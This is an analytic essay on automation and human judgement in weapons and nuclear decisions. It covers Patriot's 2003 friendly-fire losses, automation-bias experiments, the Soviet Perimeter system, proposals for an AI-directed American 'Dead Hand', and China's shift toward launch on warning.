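Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the mode was poorly suited to lower altitudes, where an unusual track might well be a friendly aircraft. In its early guidance, the Army told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for manual control.

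During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it descended, its path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the loss to several failures. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, when narrower ones based on Iraq's weapons would have been safer. The Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded a backup set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from America.

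The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and according to FlightGlobal they were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks. They believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired. British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Commanders then added a buffer by putting the launchers on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had checked again. According to Hawley, this failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode and standby had been the last barrier to firing, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and hit an American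 F-18 instead.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 sorties. Yet those two cases made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. As with nuclear alarms, when real attacks are rare, even a very small error rate means that a large share of engagements are mistakes.

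### Trained to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) replied that the problem had begun years before the war. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the fault and instructors had not taught crews about it. The Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them more practice in routines than in judging unfamiliar situations. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to track everything else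 in the air.

Hawley's account vindicates his own 1992 warning against the automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board agreed that the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software that was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were fighting. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley doubts that more training would be enough. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds when it fails. He concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

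Patriot crews needed to be more sceptical of their software, while the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust theirs. A general instruction to trust the software less, or more, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to advice in a similar task. They surveyed 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly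 made the advice right or wrong. People could then change their answer.

Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. That probably understates how often people switched when the advice contradicted them. If the advice was wrong as often as it was right, it would have disagreed with about half of first answers, so people may have switched in nearly half of those cases. The figure includes people who switched to the correct answer, so not all of the switching was bias. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

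Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after 20 per cent of its recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more deferential, but few people were near the top of the scale, and those who know AI well may differ in other ways.

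The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. Patriot crews were better trained for the task, but their instructors had told them to trust the system, and they had reason to fear that a missile was coming at them. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. The rate clearly varies a lot with the task, so neither figure is a safe estimate for a real crew. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat themselves worry that officers who defer to software throughout their careers will never develop the judgement to overrule it.

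### Formal approval and informed judgement

Formal approval means that a weapon cannot fire until a person agrees. Informed judgement means that the person could have discovered that the answer should be no, and could then have refused. The difference matters just as much when officers review targets that software has recommended, as in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Informed judgement requires at least four things:

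- **Time to check.** Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that AI may save less time than its supporters expect in nuclear warning, because people then have to verify its output. They also discuss press reports from Gaza, where an anonymous source said that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each AI-recommended target. No incoming missile set that limit. According to the reports, pressure from superiors to approve more targets did. Minimum review times could help with that kind of haste, but not with a missile a minute away.
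- **Independent information.** Four men on the Vincennes thought the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If three were repeating the fourth, their agreement added nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little beyond its own radar.
- **Training in how the system fails.** An operator who has never seen Patriot mistake an aircraft for a missile has little reason to suspect that it is doing so now.
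- **Authority to refuse.** Rogers had it. Patriot operators had it on paper, in an organisation that discouraged them from questioning the system. Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers who override an AI recommendation will take the blame if they are wrong, whereas those who accept it can blame the AI.

People who accepted the machine's output could still be blamed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the Army taught them.

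### When there is no time for judgement

Defenders of automation reply that some weapons make it unavoidable. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf because Iran could fire Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a few minutes' notice, and they would arrive within seconds. Hawley accepts that people cannot handle each step of a ballistic missile interception, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, but acknowledged that the missiles were relatively slow.

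Requiring extra approval before firing is also risky. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley writes that this effectively removed them from combat, since a ballistic missile would often have hit before they got permission. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that they needed to stop.

This is a good argument for intercepting ballistic missiles automatically. It is weaker when the target might be an aircraft. The British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Officers can also make some of the judgements in advance, by narrowing the criteria for a threat, keeping friendly aircraft out of the line of fire and switching off the automatic mode when many of them are in the area.

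The argument is weaker still for retaliation. An interceptor launched at a false track usually hits nothing, and the F-18 was lost because it happened to be nearby, but a nuclear missile launched in response to a false track would still hit its target. Automatic defences can also give leaders more time, because a government that expects to stop a few incoming missiles has less reason to fire its own before it knows what is happening.

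## Perimeter and automatic nuclear retaliation

Automatic retaliation could in theory give leaders time as well. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. It was meant to get a launch order to Soviet missiles even after an attack had killed the people who would normally give one. Even missiles that survive an attack in hardened silos are useless if nobody can order their launch.

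### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet records are patchy, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how Perimeter fitted into the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the sensors. Together they suggest the following sequence:

1. After a warning of attack, the Soviet leader would confer with the military leadership, probably the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear briefcases. This was not an order to launch. In peacetime the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command changed that. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.
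2. Sensors would monitor radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could, the decision stayed with the leaders, who were free not to retaliate.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
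5. Command rockets would then take off and transmit the launch order directly to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

The rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984, when the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. At the time it looked like an ordinary test. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

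It is much less clear whether the crew in the bunker had a real choice. Blair wrote in 1993 that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead, though he later called it semi-automatic. Varfolomey Korobushin, a retired deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch everything automatically. But a year later Viktor Surikov, a retired Soviet missile designer, said the Soviets had designed such a system but the military had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

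Podvig's evidence is better because it includes Soviet documents from the period. These show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a dangerous period, after warning the adversary. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although Podvig does not know how much freedom the crew had. The word "automatic" may cause some of the confusion. The command rockets could bypass the ordinary missile crews, so the last stage of a launch could be automatic even if people in the bunker had to start it.

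### A reason to wait

Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, argued that it protected the Soviet Union against hasty decisions by its leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, no warheads would explode and nobody would launch, but if it was real, the Soviet Union could still retaliate after the leader's death.

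A small calculation shows how this could work. Let q be the chance that a warning is real, and r the chance that the country could still retaliate after waiting. A leader who launches at once starts a nuclear war by mistake with probability 1 − q. A leader who waits loses the ability to retaliate with probability q × (1 − r). If the leader thinks these two outcomes equally bad, launching looks better when

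q × (1 − r) > 1 − q, or in other words q > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 50 per cent, the leader launches once the warning seems more than 67 per cent likely to be real, and this threshold rises to 95 per cent if r is 95 per cent. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from a single sensor implied a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. A leader who doubted that the country could retaliate later would launch on that alarm, while one with a reliable Perimeter would wait for more evidence.

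For r to be high, some missiles must survive and receive the launch order. Soviet planners were fairly confident that enough would survive. One document Podvig cites assumes that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter was meant to ensure that the surviving missiles received the order.

This benefit came from reassuring Soviet leaders, so it did not depend on the Americans knowing about Perimeter. The United States never attacked, but Perimeter can have contributed little to that because it was secret. The Soviet Union did not explain its command procedures to the United States, and Blair's article made the system public only after the Cold War.

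Nobody has shown that Perimeter made a Soviet leader more patient in a crisis. The Soviet Union already planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, so the system's effect is hard to separate from the plan's. Nor has Perimeter led Russia to rule out launching before any explosions. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed for nuclear use after reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. Podvig suspects that this wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

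### The last person who could refuse

The reassurance had a drawback, because under normal procedures Soviet leaders could decide not to retaliate even after an explosion. Podvig reports that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear detonation, as an accident. A fully automatic system would have removed that choice, while Perimeter as built moved it to a few officers in a bunker, who would have had to decide without hearing from Moscow.

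Those officers would have had more time than the Patriot crews, who had about a minute. By Yarynich's account, the system allowed between 15 minutes and an hour for further signs of attack while the links to the General Staff still worked. But once the links failed, the officers might have had little independent information, and they could have formally approved a launch without being able to find out whether it was a mistake.

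The conditions made some mistakes much less likely. A false satellite alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced could not have met them, because nothing had exploded. But the two main conditions, an explosion and a loss of communications, were not independent. One nuclear explosion in Moscow, whatever its cause, could have both set off the sensors and cut communications with the leadership. The need for a preliminary command from leaders was a further safeguard, but they would have been most likely to send it in a crisis. RAND treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside a false early warning and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia.

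### The proposal for an American system

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider an automated system of its own. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time. Ballistic missiles had already cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes, and an engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with little warning.

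Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options and saw serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control.

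Their fourth option was for a president to approve responses in advance and for an AI system to detect an attack, then select and direct one of those responses. They acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the incoming threat. They also admitted that AI often fails and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They said adopting AI mattered less to them than getting the government to face the problem of time. In March 2024 they published a second article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had carried the first.

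Perimeter's conditions included explosions on Soviet soil, which let Soviet leaders wait. The proposal borrowed Perimeter's nickname but would have dropped that condition. A system that responds to an assessment of incoming weapons automates launch on warning, and a false alarm could set it off. The president would still exercise judgement, but in advance and about an imagined attack, much like the staff officers who wrote the mobilisation plans of 1914.

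*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply in the same magazine, argued that the new weapons had not changed the strategic picture much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle manoeuvres to evade missile defences, but over a long route it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command that runs American nuclear forces. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. The argument is convincing for Avangard and Poseidon but less so for cruise missiles, which can still leave a president very little time even though the danger is old.

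O'Brien's objection to the machine itself is harder to answer. A Go program always has accurate data on where the pieces are, but in a nuclear crisis an adversary would feed false data to American sensors and might then attack the sensors and communications. A system that treated lost data as a sign of attack could launch by mistake, while one that ignored such losses might fail to respond to a real attack. According to Futurism, Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that most of the training data would have to be simulated, and warned of automation bias. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a machine-learning system would be more opaque than Perimeter, which followed fixed rules.

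There are cheaper ways to make sure that somebody can retaliate. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters of last resort for submarine commanders, like those British prime ministers write. Like Perimeter, the letters allow for retaliation after the leader's death, but a naval officer has to open them and act on them.

O'Brien does want AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk at a nuclear storage site in the Arctic and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the evidence until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected it sooner could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, that nuclear warheads might already be there.

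### Experiments on automated threats

Both sides of the 2019 debate mainly asked whether retaliation would work. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked instead whether an enemy would take an automated threat more seriously. In a game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Schelling suggested that one of them could win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A leader who hands a nuclear threat to a computer might gain the same advantage, because the threat would no longer depend on a person who might hesitate at the last moment.

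Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version people controlled the launch decision, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically as soon as they detected the NATO action. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, they also read that the system was on.

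The first survey stated outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later surveys left this statement out, which weakened the contrast. Members of the public each read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving it under human control.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
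|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) | Support for defying it 9 points lower | No significant difference |

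The results for MPs matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would make the decision. Oddly, the MPs did not think the automated threat more likely to be carried out, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The effect is modest. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten MPs, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, puts the average shift at 0.18 on a seven-point scale.

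That version also included a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Most of the increase therefore came from making the threat explicit.

A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance. In the first public survey, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Putin by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived danger of an accident, even if NATO complied, by slightly more. Among MPs, the gap between the two dangers narrowed from 12.2 points to 10.9. Automation made some people more cautious, but it did not make compliance look any safer by comparison. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down. That makes sense mainly if backing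 down leads Russia to switch the system off.

Perimeter was a defensive system, intended to guarantee retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) draw on the experiments to warn that a state could also use automation to protect a conquest. Russia, for example, might invade Estonia or Poland and then use an automated threat to keep NATO out. Unlike the other four states in their comparison, Russia has not publicly committed itself to human control. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they want governments to prepare for an adversary that is tempted by one. Their article states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. However, MPs did not find the threats more credible, and the second public survey found no significant effect on willingness to back down.

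### When judgement weakens a threat

Human judgement helps to prevent accidental war because an officer can dismiss a false alarm. But it can also weaken deterrence, because an adversary knows that a leader may decide after a real attack that retaliation would save nobody, and refuse to carry out the threat. This second effect complicates the erosion argument, which assumes that human judgement supports deterrence.

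How much this weakens deterrence depends on the threat. An attacker considering a massive nuclear strike would be reckless to count on the survivors' restraint, so leaving the decision to a person weakens deterrence only a little, provided that somebody survives to make it. A threat to use nuclear weapons first to keep a conquered country is much less believable, because carrying it out would invite retaliation, so automation would add more to its credibility. But in the Estonian scenario, NATO's promise to defend Estonia is more credible because Putin can change his mind about using nuclear weapons. Automation would strengthen Russia's threat at the expense of NATO's, and might make Russia more willing to invade.

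An automated threat is also harder to prove than the experiments suggest. The participants learned from intelligence agencies that the system was on, but a real government would have to judge whether Moscow was bluffing, because the software could contain a hidden override. Russia could make the threat more convincing by removing every override, but then nobody could stop a launch after a false alarm.

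## China's move towards launching on warning

For most of its history as a nuclear power, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. Its leaders did not need a system like Perimeter to help them wait, because they had no satellites to warn them of an attack or missiles ready to fire within minutes. The Pentagon now thinks China is acquiring both.

### Riding out an attack

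Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its early leaders wanted a small force that could strike back at an enemy's cities. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. As late as 2019, China had only about 290 warheads, most of them for missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

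China also kept its warheads away from its missiles. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on a study by a US Air Force institute, describes a central depot in the Qinling Mountains from which troops move warheads by rail or road. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, crews pair warheads with missiles only when preparing for a strike.

These arrangements were a strong buffer against false alarms. Sunlight on a cloud could not have led China to launch, because at the time it had no warning satellites and kept its warheads in a mountain depot. After a real explosion, its leaders could have taken hours to find out who had attacked and agree on a response. Officially, the Politburo and the Central Military Commission must authorise nuclear use jointly, according to the Wikipedia article *Nuclear weapons of China*.

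Waiting to retaliate makes sense only if enough missiles would survive the attack. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, writes that China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and that they feared American missile defences and weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground. By the calculation used for Perimeter, if American weapons cut China's chance of retaliating after an attack from 80 to 20 per cent, its leaders would launch once a warning seemed 56 per cent, rather than 83 per cent, likely to be real. Under the old posture, a Chinese leader could not have launched on such a warning because no missiles were ready.

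### The early warning counterstrike

China calls its new posture "early warning counterstrike", which the Pentagon considers similar to launch on warning. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. The Pentagon also thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch. In December 2024 China fired several missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a counterstrike.

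These are American estimates. China has not confirmed them and describes the satellites as telecommunications satellites. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 mentions improvements in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" but does not say that China would launch before an incoming warhead explodes (Liang, 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson repeated that China follows a no-first-use policy and keeps its forces at the minimum level it needs (China Military Online, 2026, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*).

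The estimates allow a rough calculation of decision time. In the American schedule, the president must decide about 13 minutes before the first warheads land. If China needs the same margin, a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, with 4 minutes used by the alert, would leave Chinese leaders about 13 minutes to assemble, hear a briefing and decide. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes would leave them no time. According to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, expects such a posture to allow "a couple of minutes of deliberation".

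The Pentagon's count of loaded silos covers silos with missiles in them, but those missiles may not carry warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table that Kristensen and colleagues compiled in July, lists 620 Chinese warheads. Most are probably in storage, and perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026, although the researchers call this figure very uncertain. Two years earlier, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the number on missiles at about 24. In his December 2026 assessment, Zhang also finds real limits to the force's readiness.

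If these estimates are right, China could launch only a few missiles on warning in peacetime. In a crisis, its crews would have to bring out and mount more warheads, and American intelligence might interpret the convoys carrying them as preparation for a first strike. The United States keeps its own missiles ready partly to avoid such a visible change of alert in a crisis.

Chinese politics may be slowing the change. Xi Jinping has dismissed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, in a campaign against corruption. The Pentagon thinks the investigations may have led leaders to question the force's readiness. If Xi distrusts his missile officers, he has a good reason to keep the warheads in storage. Cheng also thinks Xi would hesitate to let officers launch without his order.

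### What Chinese experts write about false alarms

A 2021 article in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily used the Cold War false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation (Richter and Tom, 2026, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*). Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate the launch decision, and Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should keep control of it.

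Most of the proposals Richter and Tom found for preventing false alarms are technical. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what misleads infrared satellites and how to filter it out. Others suggest combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. Richter and Tom found hardly any proposals for rules that would slow a launch, such as requiring separate confirmation, and some enthusiasm for removing such rules. One engineer at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for eliminating security measures that had slowed command and control.

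They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives (real attacks that a system misses), whereas American military analysts were more concerned about false alarms. The Chinese concern makes sense because China's force is small and one missed attack might destroy it.

Richter and Tom conclude from this evidence that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to agree before it launches, though they admit that outsiders cannot be confident about this. The conclusion seems too strong, because China would probably keep its launch rules secret and engineers who write about infrared filters have little reason to discuss them. The Pentagon also thinks that China has the satellites and radars that a two-sensor rule would need. The literature is better evidence of what Chinese engineers are trying to build, which is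 software that merges the data from all the sensors.

### Merging the sensors

Data fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one assessment. A radar track and an infrared signal that are each too weak to identify a missile may be enough together, and the system can keep working if one sensor fails. Several Chinese studies use machine learning for data fusion, including one by people linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang.

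Fusion can weaken independent confirmation in two ways. First, officers who see only a combined result of "missile, 95 per cent" cannot tell whether satellite and radar agree, or whether one detected a strong signal, the other detected nothing, and the software gave more weight to the first. Second, all the data passes through the software, which makes it a single point of failure, much like the faulty chip at NORAD. Chinese officers could check the software's output against each sensor's data, as American officers did in 1980, only if their system keeps the separate readings.

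A second problem is where to set the alarm. Take the two illustrative sensors from the earlier example, with independent errors. Over 100 million nights with 1,000 attacks, the results would be:

| When the system sounds the alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both sensors detect a missile | About 20 | About 100 | 91% |
| If either sensor detects a missile | Usually none | About 200,000 | 0.5% |

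Real fusion software weighs the signals more finely than either rule, and a well-designed system could miss fewer attacks than the first rule without giving more false alarms. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and engineers who worry mainly about missed attacks will tend to set it closer to the second row.

Richter and Tom suggest that a safer design could use a separate program to assess each type of sensor and treat the combined verdict only as advice. They found little sign of either feature in the Chinese literature.

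An attack by cruise missiles or stealth bombers is even harder to confirm, because they give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and do not follow a predictable arc. Chinese military writers mostly discuss detecting them in order to shoot them down, which suggests that China does not plan to launch nuclear missiles on warning of such an attack.

### The case that AI gives leaders more time

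Some Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the data, separate real alarms from false ones and leave more time to decide. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, makes a similar argument about the United States. AI could sort more satellite and radar data than analysts can, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and recognise when a sensor is faulty.

During the 1983 false alarm, for example, software that tracked the positions of the sun and the satellite might have warned Stanislav Petrov within seconds that he was probably seeing reflected sunlight. He would have had no more time to decide, but a much better reason to report a false alarm.

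Software might have helped less with the other false alarms. In June 1980, a program monitoring the equipment might have noticed that the missile count was fluctuating absurdly, but officers noticed this themselves and the alert continued anyway. In 1995, a comparison with known missiles could have made things worse, because the Norwegian rocket resembled a Trident. In 1983, Soviet engineers had not foreseen that sunlight could trigger an alarm, and software trained only on earlier data might not have recognised it either. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

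AI could also save little time. By the Pentagon's figures, Chinese satellites detect a missile 90 seconds after launch and the alert arrives within four minutes of launch, so even instant analysis would save at most two and a half minutes. No software can help radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. In the American schedule, staff spend about five minutes reaching the president and the advisers, and better sensor analysis would not shorten that. The best argument for AI in early warning is therefore that it could make leaders more certain, which might let them dismiss a false alarm sooner.

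### Where the saved minutes go

If software does save two minutes, the leader by default has two more minutes to decide, because the incoming missile's arrival time sets the deadline. If crews can launch a missile from its silo in two minutes instead of five, the leader can also decide three minutes later.

An adversary can easily cancel such gains. In the calculation above, Chinese leaders would have 13 minutes against a missile from the American mainland but none against a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight. No improvement in analysis comes close to recovering those 13 minutes.

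Better warning can also let a government adopt a plan that it could not have carried out before, and this is the more important effect in China. Under the old posture, China's leaders had no decision to make while missiles were in the air. With satellites, radars and loaded silos, they will have a few minutes to decide whether to launch, so they may feel more hurried even though their warning will be better than ever before.

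An early warning counterstrike is optional, and China could build the system so that its leaders can wait until after an explosion. Whether they would wait depends on how far they trust the rest of the force to survive. According to the July table, China has 132 launchers for the long-range DF-31A and DF-41 missiles, most or all of them mobile, and six submarines with 72 warheads. Mobile launchers are useful only as long as the enemy cannot find them, and AI may make them easier to find.

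AI has had little to do with this change so far. Infrared satellites, radars and solid-fuelled missiles are enough for launch on warning, and the United States had all of them decades ago.

### How the United States compares

China's warning times are now close to those of the United States. The two countries differ more in their nuclear forces and in their rules for using them. The Chinese entries below are outside estimates, except for the official rule on who decides.

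| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a missile | Within 90 seconds | After about 1 minute |
| Warning reaches commanders | After 3–4 minutes | After about 4 minutes |
| Two kinds of sensor must agree | Unknown | Yes |
| Warheads for silo missiles | Mostly in storage | On the missiles |
| Retaliation from submarines | Six submarines, 72 warheads | Possible even after the silos are destroyed |
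| Who decides | Officially two party bodies, in practice probably Xi | The president |

If an American president doubts a warning, the United States can still rely on its submarines to retaliate. Chinese leaders have less to fall back on, and Zhang lists the submarine force among the buildup's weak points. In July 2026 China tested what was probably a JL-2, its older submarine missile, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that a missile with this range could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States, though China has apparently replaced its deployed JL-2s with longer-range missiles.

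More is publicly known about AI in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders, than in China's. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Both projects concern warning, and human operators still interpret what the warning systems detect.

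In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on some of them, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The few public projects fit this judgement, although secret ones might not. Outsiders studying China rely on research papers, which do not show which software its armed forces use.

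### Overloaded decision-makers

The argument that AI gives leaders more time assumes that they will use it well. Slovic and Lin (2026) doubt that they will in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it launches nothing, recommends no strike and makes no mistakes. It can produce warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them, and people already make poor judgements about nuclear war under pressure. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official wonders whether the other side is preparing for something.

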